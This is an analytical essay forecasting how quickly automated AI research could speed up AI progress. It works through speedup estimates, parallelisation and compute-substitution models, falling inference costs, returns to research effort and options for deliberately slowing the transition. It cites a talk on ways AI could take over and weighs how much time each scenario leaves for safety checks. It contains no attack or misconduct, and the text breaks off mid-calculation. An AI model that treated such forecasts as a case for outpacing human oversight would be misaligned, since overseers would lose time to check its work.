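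That is far below Cotra's tenfold figure. By her method, a 2.5-fold gain in labour would raise overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. The difference may be partly because AI now helps with work other than coding and the models have improved since June.

But something besides AI must have contributed to the start of the acceleration. In late 2025, Anthropic's code output per person was only 2.5 times its old level, which would have raised overall progress by about 13% even if every line was useful. METR's faster trend begins in October 2025, and the research behind it must have been done earlier, because better research takes time to reach a finished model.

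### A late effect of reasoning models?

Reinforcement learning on reasoning could explain the acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose by 14 points per year once the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar amount a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for the first acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then, so the second could be the same improvement in training reaching Anthropic later.

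This explanation fits the timing and METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It is less convincing for October 2026, when METR had seen internal evidence that AI was the main cause. But outsiders can't see that evidence, so they can't rule the explanation out.

Alternatively, Anthropic's scores may have jumped when it introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched METR's graph quite well. If so, AI might still be speeding up progress, but by less than METR's headline figure.

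The combined evidence suggests that AI now speeds up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of between 1.3 and 2. By Cotra's method, that means a roughly three- to ninefold gain in labour.

### Fast research without an automated researcher

Even the lower figures amount to a large change, and it has happened while people still choose the research questions. Earlier in the year, METR had warned of this possibility in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

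Agents with uneven abilities can speed up research a lot, even if none of them can do a researcher's whole job. Suppose agents do two-thirds of a researcher's work ten times as fast as a person would, and the researcher does the rest at the usual speed. A 30-day job then takes 12 days, two for the agents and ten for the researcher, so the researcher gets 2.5 times as much done.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the gains. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's speedup rules out the strongest version of this worry, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later.

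The first automated AI researcher will probably arrive in a field that is already moving fast. Agents may by then be doing most of the coding and running most of the experiments, whereas the slow scenario assumes that people do most of the research until engineers bring the system's cost down. An expensive new system could leave the coding and experiments to those agents and make only the decisions itself. If the agents did 90% of the job at 3% of the human cost, and the new system did the remaining 10% at ten times the human cost, the whole job would cost about as much as a human researcher.

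The fast picture can also mislead, because in it the speedup comes when the system is complete. In the 30-day example, a system that did the last third of the job at human speed would save the person ten days' work, but the project would still take 12 days. If it did that third ten times as fast, the project would take three days. So automating the last part of the job could speed up the project by a larger factor than automating everything before it, but only if the new system is fast at that part.

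## How much speed, numbers and quality each add to progress

A reasonable guess is that a huge, very fast automated workforce would improve algorithms about 4 to 13 times as fast as human staff do. Most of that gain would come from speed, and surprisingly little from the number of researchers. A workforce thousands of times larger than a company's human staff would not make AI progress thousands of times faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work and need chips to test their ideas.

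### Three imaginary companies

In a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt, with help from Eli Lifland, compares three imaginary companies that differ only in their researchers. Each has total computing power equal to 10 million H100s running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
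| Quality | nobody above today's median | like a frontier company's staff | all world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved.

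He then argues from symmetry. Moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies working time by 50. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp does the same and increases staff by a larger factor. If the first move makes progress at least 10 times as fast, the second should do at least roughly the same. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Chan and colleagues make a shorter version of the argument, saying that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as many or worked a tenth as fast.

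These figures cover algorithms only. If algorithms and chips contributed equally to progress before, and chips keep improving at the old rate, then making algorithmic progress 20 times as fast makes overall progress about 10 times as fast.

In the thought experiment, Greenblatt also assumes that costs have already fallen, so that one AI researcher working at human speed needs only a fifth of an H100. He accepts that heavy use of inference might at first leave a company with fewer and slower AI researchers, but he expects both problems to shrink quickly. So his argument is about what a fast workforce could achieve, and doesn't show that the first one will be fast.

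### What more researchers are worth

Greenblatt does allow for researchers getting in each other's way. A common way to model this is

useful labour = speed × copies^p

where p is the parallelisation exponent. If p is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Between 800 and 4,000 staff, Greenblatt's numbers imply an exponent of about 0.7, so five times the staff do 5^0.7, or about 3.1 times the work. Between 4,000 and 200,000 he lowers the exponent to 0.3, and 50 times the staff do 50^0.3, or about 3.2 times the work. In other words, he values 196,000 extra world-class researchers at little more than a tripling of the workforce. At an exponent of 0.7 they would have multiplied it by 15.

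Speed carries no such penalty in this formula, so AutomatedCorp has about 160 times (50 × 3.2) as much useful labour as NormalCorp. By Cotra's rule, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AutomatedCorp would progress about 13 times as fast. Speed alone would make it 7 times as fast, and numbers alone 1.8 times. To reach Greenblatt's figure of 20, the better quality of the staff would have to multiply useful labour by a further 2.5.

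Experiments with AI agents also show steeply diminishing returns to numbers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 copies of a small model for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up chip code and formalising proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Twenty agents working separately achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. If scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the best of N attempts will be roughly

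m + s × √(2 ln N)

Going from 100 agents to 10,000 increases the second term by only 41%.

Agents did better when they shared notes, but larger teams weren't always better. Ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents, but a single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents. By their calculation, these organisations did about as well as a single agent that wrote the same amount of text, and took about a third of the time. Nine agents working three times as fast as one would imply an exponent of 0.5.

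Adding parallel agents has helped less on research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents helped on three tasks but did no better than one on a fourth, which was based on training a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams of agents on scientific experiments and found that the largest team was never the best. It recommends using only enough agents to keep the available chips busy.

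All these agents worked on one problem at a time. A company can spread its researchers over thousands of problems, so its exponent should be higher. Greenblatt's 0.3 therefore seems suitably cautious, at least for numbers near 200,000.

### Work that has to wait

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks any fixed exponent overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress, because it implies that a company with enough of them could make progress as fast as it liked. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

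Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on useful research. Research is limited either by the number of researchers or by what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Better tools raise the ceiling. It makes no difference if the tools improve as quickly as the workforce grows, but if they improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion would be slower or might not happen at all.

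New copies of an automated researcher can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and records without months of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But copies of the same model also share its biases. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have.

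Some research steps also can't begin until earlier ones finish, which limits the value of both speed and numbers. Suppose a researcher spends four hours planning and coding an experiment that then runs for six hours. Thinking 50 times as fast shortens the cycle from ten hours to just over six, allowing only 1.6 times as many cycles in the same period. While the experiment runs, the researcher can do other work that doesn't depend on the result. The longest waits are for full training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of this waiting by improving a model it has already trained.

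Nobody has measured Trammell's ceiling. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun, with a fixed deadline, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

### Wheat, water and the balance of spending

One objection is that the symmetry may not hold. An AI company presumably divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on staff buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on chips. From that balance, losing most of the staff would be a disaster, but adding more staff without more chips might achieve little. Greenblatt compares this to a farm that would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times the water.

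He replies that the balance has already shifted enormously. The computing power used in AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom, yet neither input became useless. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, whatever they pay, so their present spending doesn't show what such people would be worth. Finally, he imagines aliens as slow as SlowCorp's staff, who could use the same objection to conclude wrongly that researchers like ours would barely help them.

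But the aliens could tell that they were short of labour. SlowCorp's 800 people would have the equivalent of 500 million H100s for their week, more than 600,000 each, and would hardly ask for more. Researchers at real companies do want more chips, and one of the five whom Forethought interviewed described a backlog of experiments waiting to run.

The objection can be made precise with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Below 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on progress, however much labour a company adds. If both inputs start out equally important, then

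progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square-root rule. The table shows the effect of giving SlowCorp 160 times less useful labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp 160 times more, ignoring differences in quality.

| Elasticity (σ) | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
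| 0.7 | 41 times | 3.9 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 18 times | 8.9 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 13 times | 13 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 2.9 times | 55 times | no limit |

The two companies' results are symmetrical only when σ is 1. At lower values, SlowCorp does worse than Greenblatt's minimum of 10 times slower, and AutomatedCorp gains less. So a person who expects a severe shortage of computing power can also agree that SlowCorp would be severely slowed. We therefore can't use the intuition about SlowCorp to determine how fast AutomatedCorp would be without independent evidence about σ.

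Epoch AI has argued that a software-only explosion would soon fizzle out, using a value of 0.7 estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses this argument. However, manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI companies. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

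dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research and L is labour. θ is a constant, φ describes how existing progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ is a penalty for doing research in parallel. F combines K and L as in the formula for σ above.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ alone to be greater than 1. A constant human staff could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which they find fairly implausible.

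To estimate it, they looked at what companies bought as prices changed. A company that wants the cheapest mix of staff and chips will follow

ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became far cheaper and the companies used much more of it per employee. That estimate implies that labour can easily replace computing power.

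However, an experiment that was large in 2016 may reveal little about a model in 2024. In their other version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best models:

frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than the main training run an experiment can be while still teaching a company as much, so x is 1,000 if an experiment a thousandth the size is enough. Training runs grew so quickly that frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives σ as −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without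 extra experiments.

Companies may therefore have bought more computing power because it was a cheap replacement for labour, as in one version, or because larger models required it, as in the other.

The data are too weak to decide between these explanations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Once the second version controls for training compute, only the companies' headcounts are left to explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same year, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier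 findings inconclusive and suggests randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down.

Neither extreme is very plausible. Some techniques need large models. One of Forethought's interviewees doubted that training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, would improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and better methods might let them predict more. A company with plenty of labour and few chips could also aim for a smaller model, so that it could run more experiments close to full size. An elasticity between 0.7 and 1 seems a fair guess, which would make AutomatedCorp's algorithmic progress 4 to 13 times as fast as NormalCorp's.

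### Thirty fast copies of every colleague

In interviews from March 2024, Forethought collected estimates from AI researchers. The scenario was 30 copies of every colleague, each 30 times as fast. Together the copies would do 900 times as much thinking, but computing power for experiments would grow only at its usual rate.

| Researcher | Normal amount of progress | Time needed with the copies | Speedup |
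|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |

The median researcher's estimate was 3.3 times. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.3, the copies provide 83 times the useful labour. Under the square-root rule, this gives 9 times the algorithmic progress, or about 5 times the overall progress if chips and algorithms previously contributed equally. The median estimate was therefore a little more pessimistic than the rule, and it fits an elasticity of about 0.8.

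Most of the disagreement was about how much more research the same chips could support with better thinking. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, while researcher 3 thought it would make it 10 times as fast. Five guesses are weak evidence, especially as the interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks, but the guesses do make the most extreme results in the table for σ look unlikely.

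### A few experts or a fast crowd

Earlier estimates suggested that a first system costing 100 times as much to run as today's models might give a company 12,000 automated researchers. The table shows what they would add to NormalCorp's 4,000 people under the square-root rule. It also shows what would happen if NormalCorp instead replaced its staff with 240 copies working at 50 times human speed, which is the same total amount of AI work. Both cases assume that all the researchers are equally good.

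| Workforce | Algorithmic speedup if p = 0.3 | Algorithmic speedup if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people and 12,000 copies at human speed | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 240 copies at 50 times human speed, without the people | 4.6 times | 2.6 times |

So 12,000 automated researchers working at human speed would add less to progress than their number suggests. The company could make more progress with the same total amount of work by running fewer copies faster, but speeding up the copies reduces the total work the hardware can do. In Dean's example, the same chips could run 440,000 copies, or 1,000 copies that were each 30 times as fast. The faster copies make more progress only if the parallelisation exponent is below about 0.56. At 0.3 they make nearly five times as much progress as the slower copies, and at 0.7 less than half as much.

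Extra speed also helps only if researchers can make good use of the extra time, and today's agents often can't. When Wang and colleagues doubled an agent's working time on one task from 6 to 12 hours, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Using two cooperating agents for six hours raised it by 5.4 points. An automated AI researcher would have to be much better than today's agents at sustaining progress, as good human researchers are.

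Many mediocre agents can match a few better ones when a program can score the results. Wang and colleagues compared teams of their small model with five agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at the same total price. The small model's teams won on four of eight tasks. Much of AI research can't be scored by a program, and adding copies of an agent doesn't help with work that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating improvements that provide more AI labour from those that let AI do more of the tasks that previously only people could do.

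Quality matters most if computing power is the bottleneck. Suppose σ is 0.7 and AutomatedCorp is 3.9 times as fast as NormalCorp. Doubling its useful labour again would raise this only to 4.2. Choosing experiments that were twice as informative would raise it to 7.2, because that has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Speed matters most if labour can replace experiments more easily. Numbers alone matter least in both cases, unless a program can check the work cheaply.

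A company with only a few slow automated researchers should therefore have them choose experiments for everyone else. As ordinary members of a staff of 4,000, 120 copies working at human speed would increase algorithmic progress by about 1%. If they instead chose experiments well enough to make the company's average experiment 20% more informative, they would increase progress by about 10%.

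## How quickly a slow system would become a fast one

The first automated AI researcher probably won't stay expensive for long. If it costs 100 times as much as a human, recent price trends would bring it down to human cost in about two years, and its own work on efficiency could shorten that time. But the slow period could last anywhere from months to most of a decade under different reasonable assumptions.

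### The falling price of a fixed ability

Chan and colleagues cite price falls of 9 to 900 times per year, which come from measurements Epoch AI published in March 2025. Epoch AI measured how quickly cheaper models caught up with earlier leading ones on six benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 did better on the same PhD-level science questions for 12 cents per million. Prices fell fastest in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI warned that these faster falls might not continue.

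Prices per token can mislead, because a reasoning model may write far more tokens to reach the same score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead priced whole benchmark runs, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On science questions, the highest scores became 31 times cheaper each year and the lowest only 1.7 times cheaper.

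The cost of hard coding tasks may be falling even faster. A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, reports a decline that amounts to about 64-fold a year.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's reply to Ord, also estimates very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. One of its examples comes from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, but at the same writing speed it would have finished in about a ninth of the time. A slow, costly system could therefore become fast sooner than it becomes cheap.

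### Better software and cheaper chips

Part of the fall in prices comes from competition, which wouldn't help a company that runs its own AI researcher, because it pays for the chips whatever the market price. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of computing. After also adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of achieving a given score by a factor of about three each year.

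A company can also buy more chips, which lets it run more copies of the system but doesn't make each copy cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6. Getting more agent work out of the same computing capacity therefore accounted for a factor of only about 1.8.

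The threefold figure is probably too low for the first automated AI researcher, because prices fall fastest for the most advanced abilities. The system would also be unusually wasteful if its developer had used every available trick to get it working, which would leave more room for savings. But Epoch AI gives reasons why the price might fall more slowly. Models below some size may not work well as general agents, however developers train them. Distilled models also do better on benchmarks than in general use, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how quickly the underlying ability gets cheaper.

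### From 100 times human cost to 3%

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, then

years needed = ln(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The table applies this to a system that starts at 100 times human cost. The last column extends the decline to 3% of human cost. Today's agents cost roughly that share of an engineer's pay on short tasks, counting only tokens.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach human cost | Time to reach 3% of human cost |
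|---|---|---|
| 3 times (algorithms alone) | 4.2 years | 7.4 years |
| 9 times (Epoch AI's slowest, 2025) | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 31 times (highest science scores) | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 900 times (Epoch AI's fastest, 2025) | 8 months | 14 months |

A starting cost of 100 times is pessimistic. If the whole job takes 100 times as much inference per hour of work as today's short tasks, the system would cost about three times as much as an engineer, but about 70% as much as a researcher paid $1 million a year. If its cost fell tenfold each year, it would reach 3% of the researcher's cost in about 1.4 years.

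The trends in the table also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI help doubles the pace of software progress, better algorithms will cut costs ninefold a year instead of threefold. A total cost reduction of tenfold a year would then become 30-fold, and the system that started at 100 times human cost would reach parity in 16 months instead of 24.

The company might spend these savings on a better system instead of a cheaper one. Developers have often done this, so the cost of running Gundlach and colleagues' benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Prices for a given class of model also fall much more slowly than prices for a given ability. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that class prices took 1.1 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The newest AI researcher might therefore always be expensive, but this wouldn't prolong the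 slow period, because the company could still run the older one cheaply and in large numbers.

### When AI does the research

AI researchers could make themselves cheaper to run, which would let the company run more of them and find the next saving sooner. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson illustrated this with one AI that takes three months to write three research papers. The papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If ideas then become harder to find and the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies can still write them in two months, so progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down.

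Chan and colleagues use an equation for this that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how quickly it improves. E is effective research labour, from people and AI together. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of improvement. The higher the exponent β, the faster ideas get harder to find as software improves. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on compute and data for simplicity.

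Once AI does all the research, better software means more labour. If software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many researchers, then E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, keeps a constant pace when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1. In Davidson's example, where λ is 1, r is 2.4 in the accelerating case and 0.7 in the slowing case.

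### Seventeen months to a tenfold speedup

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the time software currently needs to double the efficiency of training. The total is

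4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure assumes that AI does all the work and that progress starts at today's pace, which would be the case if the first system were just productive enough to replace the staff. A company that started with millions of fast AI researchers would see a large jump in the pace of progress immediately, and the feedback would add to that jump.

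The λ value of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the labour would multiply progress by 2.6, but researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. The growth of software and of research effort gives a more direct estimate of the ratio r than of λ or β, and the same r can go with a much slower acceleration. With λ at 0.7 and r unchanged, the tenfold speedup takes 32 months.

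### When the first copies are too few to matter

The assumption that E grows in step with A fails if the first system is too expensive to replace many people. If a company with 4,000 research staff can afford 120 copies, each as productive as one person, its research labour rises by only 3%. Doubling the copies' efficiency adds another 3%, but β makes the next improvement about twice as hard to find. If nothing else changed, each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last, and it would take roughly a decade for the copies to do as much research as the staff.

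In practice, companies also hire people, buy chips and use cheaper agents, which is partly why software has kept improving so quickly. If those efforts keep the doubling time at 4.5 months, the 120 copies would match the staff after about five doublings, or about two years. The table shows how long this would take for different starting numbers of copies, assuming that each doubling of software quality lets the same chips run twice as many copies.

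| Copies at the start | Time to match 4,000 people on the same chips | Time if the company also triples its chips each year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 23 months | 14 months |
| 1,200 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12,000 | none | none |

Chan and colleagues' 17 months would begin only after this wait, so a company that started with 120 copies and the same chips would need more than three years to reach a tenfold speedup. For most of that time, people would still do much of the research.

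The company could shorten the wait by giving its AI researchers more chips. In the 2025 interview *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Greenblatt roughly estimated that OpenAI used a quarter of its compute to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. He suggested that after automating its research, a company might use a fifth of its compute to run AI workers and almost none to serve customers. The 120 copies in the table use 6% of the chips. A fifth of the chips would support 400 copies, which would match the staff in 15 months instead of 23 on the same chips.

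### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with growth in software efficiency. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is very large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1, and one goes as low as 0.38.

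How long the slow period lasts depends heavily on r. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and β is 1.01. Software then becomes 100 times better in about 16 months if r is 1.4, 30 months if r is 1, and almost five years if r is 0.7. So even with r below 1, a system that started at 100 times human cost would eventually become cheap, but its developers and everyone else would have years to prepare.

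The paper counts are a crude measure because they include only papers about language, while language models also depend on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, its staff at 0.85, and software efficiency at about 1.1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, the combined input grew at 1.15, which gives an r of just under 1.

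Scarce compute could lower r much further. If labour grows but the compute for experiments doesn't, only the third of research input that comes from labour keeps increasing. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates of r by three, which puts every central estimate below 1. An r of 1.4 becomes 0.46, and the hundredfold improvement takes about nine years instead of 16 months. That forecast is too slow because it assumes the company stops adding chips, but a real chip shortage would still slow the improvement.

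Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research measure how efficiently developers can train models, not how efficiently they can run them. A slow system would need to become cheaper to run, and nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns there. Chan and colleagues also note errors in the other direction. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and one excellent researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The published estimates slightly favour an r above 1 while compute is growing, but they are too uncertain to plan around.

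### Two arguments for a short wait

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the transition would be quick. They expect that shortly after full automation, a company could run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Estimates of how fast language models were becoming more efficient ranged from a doubling every eight months for training to a doubling about every four months for running costs. The eight-month figure left out improvements made after training, and the four-month figure included cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both. They found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which implies an r above 1. On that basis, the first fully automated system could lead to dramatically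 better ones within months, even on the same chips.

If costs halve every six months, however, a system that starts at 100 times human cost needs 3.3 years to reach parity. The much faster timescale depends on the large workforce already existing.

In his 2023 talk, Davidson conceded that the first system might have to generate a thousand tokens to equal one second of a good researcher's thought. But his example company had enough chips to generate 40 million tokens a second, which would still equal 40,000 people thinking at once. He added that later systems would need only a few tokens for each second of human thought. His argument about the first system depends on the thousand-token figure. If it needed a million tokens instead, the company would have the equivalent of only 40 people.

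Greenblatt also expects a small, slow workforce to become large and fast soon. In the 2025 interview, his median guess was that full automation would make progress about 20 times as fast for a few months or years. He expected algorithms to improve by five to six orders of magnitude in the first year, whereas Chan and colleagues' nine doublings amount to less than three in 17 months. Much of the gap comes from Greenblatt's starting point, which was the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. He was also very unsure, and in his 25th-percentile case, progress after full automation is "just barely faster" than before.

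So neither argument shows that a truly expensive first system would become cheap within months. Both are more convincing for a system that starts with 12,000 copies than for one that starts with 120.

### Waiting for the next model

The equation assumes that every improvement immediately makes the whole workforce better, but many improvements take effect only when the company has trained a new model, which can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling already takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

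In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that leaving it out of the usual equations exaggerates how explosive progress can become. If r is above 1, progress in the equation without delays speeds up without limit as a particular date approaches, and becomes infinite by that date. No one expects the infinity to happen literally.

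Ord illustrates this with an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the work of doubling computing speeds, and then runs on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each round of improvement must take at least, say, three months, there can be only four rounds a year. Progress can still be enormous, because each round may bring a larger gain than the last, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

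Some generation times are much easier to shorten than others. Ord puts the time to design a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines at decades, to design better pre-training at months, and to improve the software around a model at seconds. Those software improvements would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time could fall no further, and finally level off.

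*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds a fixed delay to the equation Chan and colleagues use. With r above 1, progress keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite, and eventually the pace rises by a factor of about r over each delay period. If the delay is three months and progress was steady beforehand, Chan and colleagues' tenfold speedup takes about three years instead of 17 months.

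The same limit applies to the price of a slow system. If each new model makes the AI researcher three times cheaper, it will take five models to go from 100 times human cost to below human cost. That is 15 months if a new model arrives every three months, and 30 months if one arrives every six.

A company can shorten the wait for its next model by training it for less time. In Davidson's example, a company's software has become 10,000 times more efficient since it trained its last model. If it trained the next one for one month instead of three, it would use a third of the training compute but keep most of the efficiency gain and have the model two months sooner. The company can also make its existing model cheaper to run without training a new one from scratch. Such savings could bring down the cost of a slow system quite quickly, even if making it more intelligent took much longer.

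In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't rule one out. But his paper doesn't suggest that progress would be slow. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup stopped there, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Slowing down on purpose

A company or government could also choose to prolong the slow period. Davidson said in a talk at Anthropic that he hoped developers would want to proceed cautiously, with people still approving some of the AI's decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period, or prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centers. If a rule let software efficiency double only every six months, progress would be only a little slower than it is today.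 A system that started at 100 times human cost would then take 40 months to match human cost, however many AI researchers worked on it.

A rule meant to prolong the slow period would have to cover efficiency as well as capability. A company forbidden to build a more capable AI researcher could still cut the cost of running its existing one by a factor of 100 and run 100 times as many copies. The slow period would then end as soon as it would have without the rule.

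## How much time and labour each picture leaves for safety research

A slow first system would give safety researchers more months to work and more human time to check results. A fast one would give them far more AI labour, over a thousand times as much in the example below. That labour would help most on problems where a test can score the answer, and AI agents already do better than experienced people on some of these. On problems where only human judgment can tell good work from bad, nearly all the extra work would go unchecked, so the slow picture is probably safer.

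### Two years or three months

Suppose a company's first automated AI researcher supplies 2,000 researcher-equivalents, and 24 months pass before the system is cheap and numerous. In the fast alternative it supplies 20 million, as Chan and colleagues estimated, and much stronger systems follow after three months. In both cases the company puts 5% of this AI labour into safety research and employs 200 people to check the results. Then

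AI safety labour = researcher-equivalents × safety share × years

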